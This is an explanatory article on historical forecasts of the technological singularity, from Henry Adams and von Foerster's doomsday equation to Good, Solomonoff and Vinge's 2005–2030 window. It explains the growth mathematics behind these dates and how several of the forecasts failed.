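# Forecasts of when the technological singularity will arrive

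## What a singularity forecast claims

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point after which technological change becomes too fast or too strange for people to follow or control. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite or an equation stops giving answers. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied it to human history in 1958, in a tribute to his colleague John von Neumann, recalling a conversation they had about accelerating technology and where it seemed to be heading. Forecasters have since predicted dates for the singularity, a few of which have passed and many of which fall within the next few decades. Some forecasters expect no singularity at all.

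Forecasts differ partly because people disagree about the future and partly because they use "singularity" to mean different things. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2010) lists nine meanings: accelerating change, technology that improves itself, an intelligence explosion, the arrival of superintelligence, a horizon past which nobody can predict, a shift to a new form of organisation, a crisis of complexity, the moment when growth stops speeding up and begins to slow, and progress that becomes infinite in finite time. Many writers combine several of these in one argument. Two people can both forecast a singularity in 2045 even if one expects growth to peak and slow that year and the other expects it to explode.

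### Three claims and an earlier event

Most dated forecasts make one of three claims, and it pays to know which before comparing the years.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used "singularity" to mean the creation of minds more intelligent than people. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called superhumanity its essence; without it, he thought, there would only be a glut of technical riches. A forecast in his sense gives the date by which such a mind will exist. The British statistician I. J. Good had earlier argued that a machine that far surpasses every human intellect could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, called this process an "intelligence explosion". Other forecasters fit a curve to world population or economic output, using equations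 that need not include machines. They find that the growth rate has itself been rising, and extend the curve to the year in which it becomes infinite.

These claims are hard to reconcile. In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), the AI research organisation that supports his work, Eliezer Yudkowsky considered someone who extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of computing power) smoothly to 2099. That person assumes that the curve barely changes when minds smarter than people take over the research. If Good was right, the curve should steepen sharply at that point. Nobody can say anything about 2099 if Vinge's strongest statements are right, because guessing what the new minds will do would require being as clever as they are.

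The claims can also come true at different times, or one can come true without the others. For example, machines could surpass people without runaway improvement. In the simplest model that Sandberg reviews, human intelligence stays at a constant level X while machine intelligence grows linearly as a + bt. Machines pass people at t = (X − a)/b and stay ahead, although their rate of improvement never increases. People might still experience the crossing as sudden, because they notice differences between minds near their own level much more readily than differences between minds far below it.

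A runaway could also begin without any mind above the human level. Toby Ord (2026) observes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that some recent models of an intelligence explosion actually describe an explosion of labour. In these models, AI that does research about as well as a person finds ways to run on less computing power. The same chips can then run more of these artificial researchers, who find further savings, so the workforce multiplies even though no researcher becomes more intelligent.

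The statistical curves can stop fitting the data for reasons unrelated to AI. World population, for example, grew faster than exponentially for most of recorded history but has fallen below that curve since about 1970.

A fourth event, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), comes before any singularity caused by machines. AGI is AI that matches people across nearly all mental work. Good and Vinge both treated human-level machines as a separate, lesser achievement, and both expected machines that surpass people to follow quickly. Good thought it fairly probable that engineers who could build a machine of ordinary intellect could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

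How quickly the singularity would follow AGI is an open question. Sandberg works through a 1985 model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff that starts when machines reach near-human ability in a field such as computer science. Computing power per dollar doubles every four years at first, then faster as machines add to the research community. If spending on AI initially adds the equivalent of one research community each year, the model's growth curve goes to infinity in about five years. At a tenth of that spending it takes about eleven years, and at a hundredth more than twenty-one. These figures deserve little trust as predictions, but they show that the singularity could come years after AGI, so a survey about when AGI will arrive does not measure when respondents expect the singularity.

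### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth follows the equation

dx/dt = kx

At any moment, x grows at a rate equal to a fixed share, k, of its current value. The solution is x(t) = x₀e^(kt), where x₀ is the starting value, and x doubles every 0.69/k years. At 2% a year, a doubling takes about 35 years, whether x is a thousand or a trillion. The curve becomes very steep, but it never diverges, because x is finite at every date.

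Hyperbolic growth needs one change:

dx/dt = kx^(1+d), with d greater than zero

The growth rate (dx/dt divided by x) is now kx^d, which rises as x rises. Integrating the equation gives

x(t) = [x₀^(−d) − dkt]^(−1/d)

The bracket shrinks at a constant rate and reaches zero at t_c = 1/(dkx₀^d), when x becomes infinite. Forecasters call t_c the critical time or critical date. Any positive d, however small, produces one, as the physicists Johansen and Sornette (2001) point out in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*.

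A quantity can double infinitely many times before a fixed date if each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Johansen and Sornette illustrate this with a sum in their essay *2050*. If the growth rate doubles whenever the quantity doubles (the case d = 1) and the first doubling takes 100 years, the second takes 50 years, the third 25 and the fourth 12.5. The infinite series 100 + 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … adds up to exactly 200 years. The table compares this curve with an exponential that has the same first doubling.

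| Year | Exponential, doubling every 100 years | Hyperbolic, d = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| 100 | 2 | 2 |
| 150 | 2.83 | 4 |
| 175 | 3.36 | 8 |
| 187.5 | 3.67 | 16 |
| 199.8 | 3.99 | 1,000 |
| 200 | 4 | infinite |

For the first century, the exponential curve is ahead of the hyperbolic one. Sornette and Cauwels (2014) warn in *Financial bubbles* that hyperbolic growth is deceptive in this way, because its slope is gentle for most of its course and steepens sharply only near the end.

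The date depends heavily on d. If d is 0.1 instead of 1, and the first doubling still takes 100 years, each doubling is only about 7% shorter than the one before. The series still has a finite sum, but it is nearly 1,500 years.

A curve can grow faster than any exponential and still have no critical date. Ord gives the example dx/dt = x log x. Its solution is a double exponential, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially, but its value is finite at every date. Ord notes that the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whom many readers will associate with the singularity more than anyone else, preferred this form because he found it hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. Kurzweil's dates must therefore be based on something other than a divergence.

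### Where the year comes from

A forecaster who works with an exponential curve picks a level X that seems important, such as the computing power of a human brain, and calculates when the curve will reach it. The time is t = ln(X/x₀)/k, where x₀ is the starting level and k is the growth rate. An exponential curve has no special year of its own, so the choice of X determines which year the forecaster calls the singularity.

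The estimate chosen for the brain's computing power can move the forecast date by decades. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop where some participants put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, while others held a view of the neuron that implied a gap of up to ten billion. Suppose computing power doubles every eighteen months. A thousandfold gap would close after ten doublings, around 2007, and a gap of ten billion after about 33 doublings, around 2042. The two groups could therefore agree on the growth of computing and still differ by 35 years. To forecast a singularity from either date, the forecaster must also argue that enough hardware leads to the right software.

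A divergence date doesn't depend on an arbitrary threshold, because the fitted curve determines it. But the forecaster has to estimate d and k from rough historical data and assume that the same law of growth holds almost until that date, when x is far outside the recorded range.

This growth pattern cannot continue all the way to the critical date. In the 200-year example, the twentieth doubling ends less than two hours before that date, and the thirtieth about six seconds before it. No human population can double in a few seconds, and neither can an economy that has to build things. Ord turns this objection into a theorem about feedback loops. Each turn of a loop takes time, whether it involves raising children, designing chips or training a new AI model. If that time never drops below some minimum, only finitely many turns fit before any given date, and x stays finite no matter how much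 each turn adds. For x to become infinite, the time per turn would have to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many turns to fit before the critical date.

Ord doubts that anybody in the field expects a literal infinity, and Sandberg says that few, if any, think infinite progress plausible. Sandberg compares the infinity to those in theories of gravity. Physicists take these as signs of where the theory stops applying, and continue to use it elsewhere. A hyperbola could likewise describe growth well for a long time, or for a short period in which capabilities rise enormously, and then stop fitting.

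The critical date is best read as a deadline before which the growth law must give way to another regime. Johansen and Sornette compare the change to a phase transition, such as ice melting into water, and apply the same reasoning to "log-periodic" curves, in which oscillations crowd together as the critical date approaches. The equation does not describe the regime that follows. Growth might level off, collapse, or settle at a high and steady rate. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, sees more reason to treat the singularity point as the start of a long slowdown than as the start of an explosion. The change can also come well before the deadline. Population growth peaked in 1970, about eighty years before the critical date Johansen and Sornette calculated.

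Economists who write of an "economic singularity" usually mean unbounded acceleration of economic growth. The same caution about the infinity applies to them.

### Calendar dates and distances

A forecast of "in thirty years" differs from one of "by 2030" because the thirty years can start again each time somebody repeats the phrase. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and Vinge responded by naming calendar years, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. When he wrote that, 2030 was 37 years away. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, kept the same window, though 2030 was by then only 20 years away. If he had kept the 37-year gap instead, his latest date would have moved to 2047. For any forecast, both the predicted year and the gap at the time of writing are worth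 recording, because a forecaster can look consistent on one and inconsistent on the other.

Forecast dates that have not yet passed fall into three ranges by calendar year. The short range runs to the end of 2030, the middle range runs from 2031 to 2060, and the long range covers later dates and the view that no singularity will ever come. "Never" is grouped with the late dates because someone who says 2150 and someone who says never both expect no singularity by 2060. An old forecast can have a short-range date even though its author was looking far ahead. For example, a 1960 calculation from world population, which Johansen and Sornette later extended, gave a date of 2026, then 66 years away.

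## The first computed dates: accelerating history from 1909 to 1960

The American historian Henry Adams was among the first to calculate a date. He finished his essay "The Rule of Phase Applied to History" on 1 January 1909, and his brother Brooks later published it in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. Adams took the idea of a phase from physical chemistry, where ice becomes water and water becomes steam at critical points. He supposed that human thought also changes phase, under pressure from the natural forces that people learn to use. He estimated that society commanded a thousand times more power in 1900 than in 1800, or ten doublings in a century.

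Adams thought it beyond dispute that a religious phase gave way to a mechanical one around 1600, the time of Galileo, Bacon and Descartes. He provisionally ended the mechanical phase in 1900, because the dynamo and the new physics of electricity had by then changed the direction of thought. He then assumed that each phase moves at the square of the previous phase's average speed, and that its length in years is the square root of the previous phase's length.

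| Phase | Length in years | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Religious | 90,000 (300 squared) | 1600 |
| Mechanical | 300 | 1900 |
| Electric | about 17.5 | 1917 |
| Ethereal | about 4 | 1921 |

On this scheme, thought would reach the limit of its possibilities in 1921. Adams also tried ending the mechanical phase a century later, making it 400 years long. The next two phases would then last 20 years (the square root of 400) and about 4.5 years (the square root of 20), which moves the end to about 2025. He would not say what came next. Thought might enter an indefinitely long stationary period, or people might gain control of cosmic forces, with consequences as surprising as the change from water to vapour.

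The arithmetic is flawed because the answer depends on the unit of time, and changing the starting date does not fix this. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, whose square root is 60 months, so the electric phase should have ended in 1905, before Adams wrote. If the calculation is done in centuries, the same phase lasts 1.73 centuries, the square root of three, and ends in about 2073. The phases also do not converge on a critical date. Adams ended the series in 1921, but the rule would continue it forever with phases that shorten towards one year, because repeated square roots approach one. Both of his dates have now passed, the first twelve years after he wrote and the second 116 years after.

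Adams had looked back beyond human thought to a far longer phase of animal instinct. In France in the mid-twentieth century, the philosopher François Meyer and the geologist André de Cayeux studied acceleration on that scale and argued that biological evolution had itself sped up. The philosopher Jules Vuillemin (2017) similarly opens *Effets moraux de l'accélération de l'histoire* with palaeontologists' measurements of how fast humanity's ancestors and their close relatives evolved.

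### Von Neumann's remark

The conversation with von Neumann that Ulam recalled produced no date. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) describes it in one sentence, saying that change seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. The sentence does not mention intelligent machines, and because it is a paraphrase, the word "singularity" may be Ulam's own. Ulam told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in a letter that he had written the first draft of the article in haste (Ulam, 1957).

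Near an essential singularity, a mathematical function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so it approaches no single limit, not even infinity. That fits the idea of a future that nobody can predict, although one word in a memorial article can't support much interpretation. Ulam also recorded that most of von Neumann's guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War were right. After the war, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely almost at once, but none occurred.

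### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Their paper, *Doomsday*, appeared in *Science* in November 1960, when all three were members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois. Heinz von Foerster, the senior author, was an Austrian-born physicist and a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves.

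The paper begins with exponential growth:

dN/dt = aN

Here N is the number of people and a is births minus deaths per person per year, which the authors call productivity. Biologists usually assume that a falls as the population grows, because more animals compete for the same food. If a = a₀ − a₁N, the population follows an S-shaped curve and levels off at a₀/a₁. Fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes had fit this curve reasonably well in experiments.

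Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people are different because they communicate. In the language of game theory, animals that cannot communicate play a game against one another in which one's gain is nearly always another's loss. People form coalitions, and the coalitions can join up until the whole species resembles one player in a game against nature. A bigger coalition may be better at reducing hazards and improving living conditions, so the authors let productivity rise with numbers:

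a = a₀N^(1/k)

This is hyperbolic growth with d = 1/k, and integrating it gives

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

where t₀ is the critical date, which the authors called "doomsday". A search of the literature produced 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and they dropped any that seemed merely to repeat another. A least-squares fit gave t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50, K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹ and k = 0.990 ± 0.009, so that

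N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The data deviated from this curve by about 7% on average (root mean square). Because k is so close to one, the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to population, and each doubling takes about half of the remaining time. A doubling that began in 1960 would take about 34 years. The paper gives this fraction as 0.445, which would make the doubling time 30 years, but its formula yields 0.50. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that a doubling would take about five years by 2016 and about six months by the end of 2025.

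The choice of day was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The figure 2026.87 specifies the date only to within three or four days, a span that includes the birthday. The stated error of plus or minus five and a half years gives a range from 2021 to 2032.

The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse, whose argument appears in Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما أخطأ العلماء في موعد نهاية العالم* (2026), objects that von Foerster designed the equation to reach doomsday. That is largely true, because any positive k gives a critical date. But the data also had some influence on the date. If population had grown at a steady rate for two thousand years, the best fit would have pushed k and the critical date towards infinity, and the curve would have become an ordinary exponential. The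 24 estimates instead showed growth speeding up.

The authors also suggested that their forecast was safe because it extended the record by only 4%. That is about right in years, but over those years the curve rises from three billion people to infinity, through more doublings than all of earlier history contained. The equation also fails when run backwards, as the authors admitted. It puts the first lone human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began by any estimate.

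TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster wanted an attention-getting way to show that a population growing ever faster is heading for trouble. He did not expect infinitely many people. Von Foerster's paper reasons that technology had fed people for a hundred generations and would feed them for three more, after which they would be "squeezed to death". To prevent this, it proposes a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat for population that would have to cut the birth rate by about half. Rocha (2026) argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that this proposal shows the paper was a tongue-in-cheek argument about self-regulation, so scoring it as a prediction misses its purpose. That reading doesn't fully fit the paper, in which von Foerster and his coauthors wrote that such a mechanism would be extraordinarily difficult to establish and that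 they could predict doomsday to within about ten years.

### Thirty years ahead of schedule

*Science* printed letters about the paper in 1961. According to *Apocalipsa* (2026), from the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, mathematicians and demographers called the work ridiculous and plainly absurd, and the authors defended both their mathematics and their conclusions. One objection, reported in IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), was that the model ignored practical limits on how fast the human population can grow. The historian Alan MacEachern went through von Foerster's papers and found that even von Foerster lost track of who was joking. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, MacEachern describes how von Foerster wrote a withering rebuttal to one letter, then hurriedly revised it when the journal told him the letter was a joke.

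The authors published a longer reply, "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies", in April 1962. A projection works out what follows from stated assumptions, while a forecast claims that something will happen. The 1960 paper did both. Its subtitle says that population will approach infinity *if* it keeps growing as it has for two thousand years, but the text also discusses how accurately people can predict the date.

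For a generation, the equation's critics had the weaker case. The mathematician James Serrin revisited the equation in *Science* in 1975 in "Is Doomsday on Target?", and the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby followed in 1987 with "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists both articles with the rest of the exchange. The equation's values support the later title. The table compares them, for 1 January of each year, with the actual population in rounded figures.

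| Year | Equation, billions | Actual, billions | Growth rate the equation requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 1.9% |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 2.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 14% |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 | 114% |

IBTimes UK notes that the equation did better than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s. The real population then fell behind the equation's prediction about halfway between publication and the predicted doomsday. Some accounts date this to about 1993, but *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, a 2010 conference abstract by Willms, still has the real population ahead in 1994. Willms added the data since 1960 and found that they no longer supported the model.

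### What broke the fit

Population growth had begun to slow long before the crossing. Johansen and Sornette put the peak of population growth at 1970. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that Cohen puts the peak of the growth rate in the early 1960s. Either way, the rate was at or past its peak when Serrin wrote, and by 1987 it was about 1.8% a year, well short of the 2.5% that the equation required.

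The total stayed ahead of the forecast because population grew faster during the 1960s than the equation required. The growth rate then fell below the required rate, but the surplus took about two decades to disappear. Umpleby's title was therefore accurate even though the mechanism behind the forecast had already failed. Comparing growth rates would have shown the failure long before comparing totals did, and the same is true of any forecast based on a hyperbola.

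Population could not have followed the curve all the way to doomsday in any case, because its growth rate is the birth rate minus the death rate and so can never exceed the birth rate. The highest national birth rates are around 50 per thousand people, or 5% a year. The growth rate in the equation passes 5% in about 2007, so even if nobody died and every country matched those birth rates, population would have fallen below the curve about twenty years before doomsday.

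The birth rate has since fallen to slightly less than half its 1960 level, about the cut that the peoplo-stat was supposed to deliver, though no single mechanism of that kind caused the fall. *Data końca świata 2026. Czy prognoza fizyka była błędna?* (2026), on the Polish site GeekWeek, puts the world population on 13 November 2026 at roughly 8.3 billion. It also cites the latest United Nations projection, in which population peaks at about 10.3 billion in 2084 and then declines. The error range of the 1960 fit extends to 2032, but population is growing too slowly for the equation to hold at any date within that range. Johansen and Sornette's refit of the population record had already moved the critical date to the middle of the century.

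One link in the argument about coalitions failed. More people may well have produced more technology, which is how the economist Michael Kremer later explained the long hyperbola, but after the 1960s more technology stopped producing proportionally more people. In the essay *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, Alexander (2019) traces the lost singularity to this break and adds that AI might repair it, because a society that can buy artificial researchers no longer has to wait for human ones to be born.

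## From Good's ultraintelligent machine to Vinge's 2005–2030 window

Von Foerster's equation relied on a loop in which people produced technology and technology supported more people. I. J. Good proposed a loop that needs no extra people, because machines do the inventing. He worked it out in talks in October 1962 and January 1963, and finished a first draft of his 1965 monograph that April. The argument fills a single paragraph, which breaks down into five steps:

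1. Engineers can build an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, so an intelligence explosion would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
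5. People would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

An ultraintelligent machine would, by definition, be better than any engineer at designing machines. But it might not be able to design something much better than itself, and the improvements might not continue. Suppose the first redesign adds ten points to some measure of ability, the second adds five, and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The total gain will never exceed twenty points, however many redesigns there are. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but his conclusion requires the further assumption that the gains don't shrink too quickly.

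Good was less sure that anybody would pay for the first machine. The British scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of merely average intelligence would be uneconomical, but thought double the money might buy ultraintelligence. He estimated that simulating every neuron in a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars a neuron. He compared this with an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world. An ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes", although he wasn't certain whether its value would be positive or negative. He doubted that funders would offer more than a thousandth of a Keynes, or £100 million, which was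 several hundred times less than the simulation might cost.

Good expected people working closely with computers to achieve impressive feats by about 1980, and bigger grants to follow. He thought large computers would surely run at a billion pulses per second by then. The Cray-1, the leading supercomputer of the late 1970s, ran at 80 million, and desktop processors reached a billion only in 2000. His guess about the design was more accurate than his guess about speed. He assumed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain a vast artificial neural network working in parallel, learn from reinforcement much as a child does, and need a fluent command of ordinary language.

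Good predicted the date at least three times. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation that reviewed old AI forecasts, quotes a 1959 report in which he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. He was assuming success within a hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. In 1965 he called it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. In the abstract of *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), he still expected one within a few decades, by then around 1993 or 1994.

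All of these dates have passed. The miss counts least against the 1965 forecast, which gave only slightly better than even odds and so had almost a half chance of being wrong. The sequence of forecasts is more awkward for Good. In 1959 he put the useful brain about twenty years away, and in 1970 he still put the ultraintelligent machine more than twenty years away.

### Solomonoff's infinity point

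Good never calculated how fast the intelligence explosion would go. Ray Solomonoff, who had attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that launched AI as a field, tried to do so in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985), which set out seven milestones.

| Milestone | What it consists of | Solomonoff's timing |
|---|---|---|
| A | The Dartmouth summer study group | 1956 |
| B | A general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years after 1985, more likely 2 to 25 |
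| C | A machine that does useful work on improving itself | As little as 5 or 10 years after B |
| D | A machine that can read almost any English text and use what it learns | As little as 5 or 10 years after B |
| E | Problem solving near the human level in certain fields, such as mathematics and science | A few years after C and D |
| F | A capacity near that of the whole computer science community | Not much more than 10 years after E |
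| G | A capacity many times that of the community | About 11 years after F |

He regarded the general theory as the bottleneck. Few people worked on it, and the commercial success of expert systems (programs built from the knowledge of human specialists) had drawn bright graduate students away. If "a few years" means three, Milestone G would arrive between 2015 and 2069 based on his intervals, or between 2016 and 2044 using the dates he thought likelier for the theory.

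For the last step he wrote down a model. Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let R be the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

In the first equation, the community grows faster when the same money buys more computing. In the second, computing gets cheaper faster when more researchers work on it. Solomonoff set A at (ln 2)/4, or 0.1733, so that a community of constant size doubles the computing power per dollar every four years, and a community twice as large doubles it every two years.

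The two equations reduce to one. The second can be written dx/dt = Acx, and the first allows (dc/dt)/R to replace x on the right-hand side. Integrating gives x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/2R, and putting this back into the first equation gives

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, it grows at a rate proportional to its square. This is hyperbolic growth with d = 1, so c becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive R.

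To get a calendar year, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, roughly enough to match the world's creative computer scientists, would have cost 100 billion dollars. If the price halved every four years, they would cost about 100 million dollars in 2025. Spending ten million dollars a year from then on would add a tenth of such a community annually at the 2025 price (R = 0.1), and the equation diverges about eleven years later, in 2036, a date in the middle range.

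With these values, most of the growth comes at the end. The community takes a little over five years to double. It reaches ten times its original size about fourteen months before the infinity point, and a hundred times about six weeks before. At that size, the price of computing would be halving every two weeks, faster than anyone can design and build new hardware. Solomonoff conceded that "infinity is a bit high" but thought a hundredfold increase within the eleven years very likely. He compared the effect to the inventions and discoveries of the previous hundred years, from relativity to the digital computer, arriving in a single year. He didn't call this a singularity, though the change would be too fast for people to follow.

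He identified the falling price of computing as the weak point. Past declines had depended on a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and only past performance gave him faith that more would follow. The price then fell faster than he assumed for most of the following decades. If it had halved every two years, the ten thousand machines would have become affordable in 2005 and the equation would have diverged in about 2012. No such divergence occurred, because cheap hardware could not enlarge the research community until somebody knew how to make it do research. The 2036 date therefore depends on Milestone E arriving by about 2025, which the cost calculation gives no reason to expect.

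### Vinge's four routes and one trend

Vernor Vinge published a first short essay on the singularity in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. The 2005–2030 window comes from a paper he gave at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored on 30 and 31 March 1993. A slightly changed version, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), appeared in *Whole Earth Review* that winter.

Vinge accepted Good's runaway but not his assumption that a computer had to start it. A computer might "wake up" with superhuman intelligence, or a large network might do so together with its users. People and computers might become so closely connected that the users themselves counted as superhuman, or biologists might find ways to improve the human mind directly. Having several possible routes made Vinge more confident. He thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably much easier than building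 a mind from nothing, since the hardest problems are already solved in people. He wrote that even in 1993, someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks in any written intelligence test.

Vinge concluded that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years, largely because the power of computer hardware had risen along a remarkably steady curve for decades. Platt's gibe prompted him to add the calendar years, to avoid what he called "a relative-time ambiguity". His window ends in 2030, though retellings sometimes give 2029.

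The essay therefore contains two forecasts. The thirty-year forecast expired in March 2023, and no mind had clearly met Vinge's criterion by then. The second forecast, the window outside which he would be surprised, runs until the end of 2030, which is now close. Vinge died in March 2024.

The only hardware estimates Vinge cited came from the August 1992 workshop held by Thinking Machines Corporation, a maker of parallel supercomputers. The participants disagreed widely about the brain's computing power, but most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's view that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years. That means 2002 to 2032, nearly the same as Vinge's window. He didn't say that he had based his window on this range. If he did, he left little time for software. Elsewhere in the essay he argued that programming a mind would involve many false starts, so self-aware machines would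 come only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. If hardware took until the second half of the workshop's range to match the brain, such machines would be difficult to build before 2030.

### What failure would look like

Unlike most forecasters of the singularity, Vinge described the evidence that would count against him. If single neurons compute far more than most people at the workshop believed, or if the philosophers who denied that machines can think were right, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the design work needed for further improvements. Computers would still be very powerful, but no machine would ever wake up. Progress would end, though people would probably remember the period as a golden age.

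The sign has appeared only in part. Processor clock speeds stopped rising much in about 2005, close to his date, but manufacturers then used more processors in parallel, and total computing power kept growing.

In 2003 Vinge annotated the essay, and the annotated version later appeared in *The Transhumanist Reader*. He still thought the window reasonable, but he now thought he had missed the strongest argument against a singularity. Engineers might get all the hardware they wanted and fail to organise it into anything superhuman, because large software projects would become too complex to manage. He had a half-serious law for this, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which says that the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each doubling of hardware power would then improve software by the same fixed amount, so exponential progress in chips would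 give only linear progress in what computers can do, with no runaway.

Vinge had already proposed the law in 1998, while admitting that he couldn't say what "effectiveness" measured and wasn't claiming that the law was true. He used it to identify a sign to watch for. If programmers went on specifying every step of large systems, he would bet on the law and against the singularity. If they turned to methods closer to biology, with less predictable results, he thought the singularity was likely, and that in ten or fifteen years people might describe the most powerful systems in terms better suited to animals than machines. This happened roughly as he hoped. From about 2012, neural networks, which engineers train on data instead of programming line by line, became the main method in one area of AI after another.

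In 2010, Vinge still predicted that the singularity would arrive between 2005 and 2030, although in a 2007 talk he had explored at length how it might not happen.

### The 1998 exchange

The law came out of a debate that the economist Robin Hanson organised because conversations about the singularity tended to wander. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) explains that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and 13 did. Good was invited but didn't contribute. Vinge answered each comment, and two weeks of open argument followed on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology.

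Few of the commentators disputed that machines could one day match people, but Hanson questioned whether a runaway would follow. He argued that engineers make the easiest improvements first, so each further gain in intelligence may be harder to find than the last. Computers had made engineers much more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law. A one-off rise in intelligence should also produce a one-off rise in output, not a permanently higher rate of growth. The philosopher Max More pointed out that the many existing cognitive scientists, who have human-level intelligence, had not yet made anyone smarter. He expected even a superhuman mind to spend years waiting for experiments, money and other people's cooperation, which would produce a "surge" rather than a singularity.

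Forecasters largely disagreed on dates. The Australian writer Damien Broderick reported that some scientists expected the singularity around 2050, or perhaps as early as 2020. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that Vinge's window matched his own guess exactly. He also had T-shirts printed with "Singularity 2005", which he described as a target and not a prediction. Vinge was attracted to Yudkowsky's enthusiasm but distrusted it, because successful ideologies so often claim to be both good and inevitable.

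In his replies, Vinge said he had never meant that anything would become infinite, and he agreed that the suggestion of infinity was the greatest weakness of the word "singularity". He reduced his position to two claims. Superhuman intelligence looked plausible if progress continued for another few years, and later progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress, whereas he had earlier described the future beyond that point as unknowable. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, accepted the milder wording and said that the central issue was now timing.

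Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) took this up on the email list. The programmer Hal Finney suggested comparing the total power of the world's computers with that of its brains. On current trends, he argued, computers would dominate within a few decades, and problem-solving ability might then grow as fast as computing power. Hanson replied that, even if this was the right measure, it implied an economy that doubled perhaps every two years. That would be extraordinary by historical standards, but he wasn't sure it was fast enough for Vinge's transition, which might take months or days. He also observed that growth had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains stayed the same speed, and had barely sped up during a century in which calculating machines became vastly faster. Finney answered that computers might still be too weak to matter, and that their effect could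 appear only past some threshold.

Vinge ranked his scenarios but did not defend his dates. He thought the most probable scenario was a very sudden takeoff starting from large numbers of small connected computers. The second most probable was no singularity at all, because programmers would fail to manage complexity. Hanson then gave up, concluding that by "singularity" Vinge just meant that big changes would come with superhuman minds. He considered Vinge's dramatic opinions about when and how fast this would happen to be separate from the concept and to lack a public defence.

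That verdict on the dates seems fair. The window rests on a hardware trend, one workshop and Vinge's judgement, which nobody can check.

### What has to happen by the end of 2030

Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event *occurred* after 2030. Taken literally, this allows for the event never occurring, which he ranked as the second most likely outcome. If there were no superhuman intelligence on 1 January 2031, the window would have passed without the event, but Vinge would not quite be refuted unless the event happened later, in 2035 for example.

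Vinge's window holds only if a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field exists by the end of 2030. AGI would not be enough, nor would a system that beats every specialist in mathematics or programming but not in other fields. The runaway could finish later, because Vinge was dating the creation of the mind. In his 2003 annotations, he allowed for a "hard takeoff" of a few hundred hours and a "soft takeoff" of decades or even more than a century. With a soft takeoff, people might argue for years about whether they had already passed the threshold.

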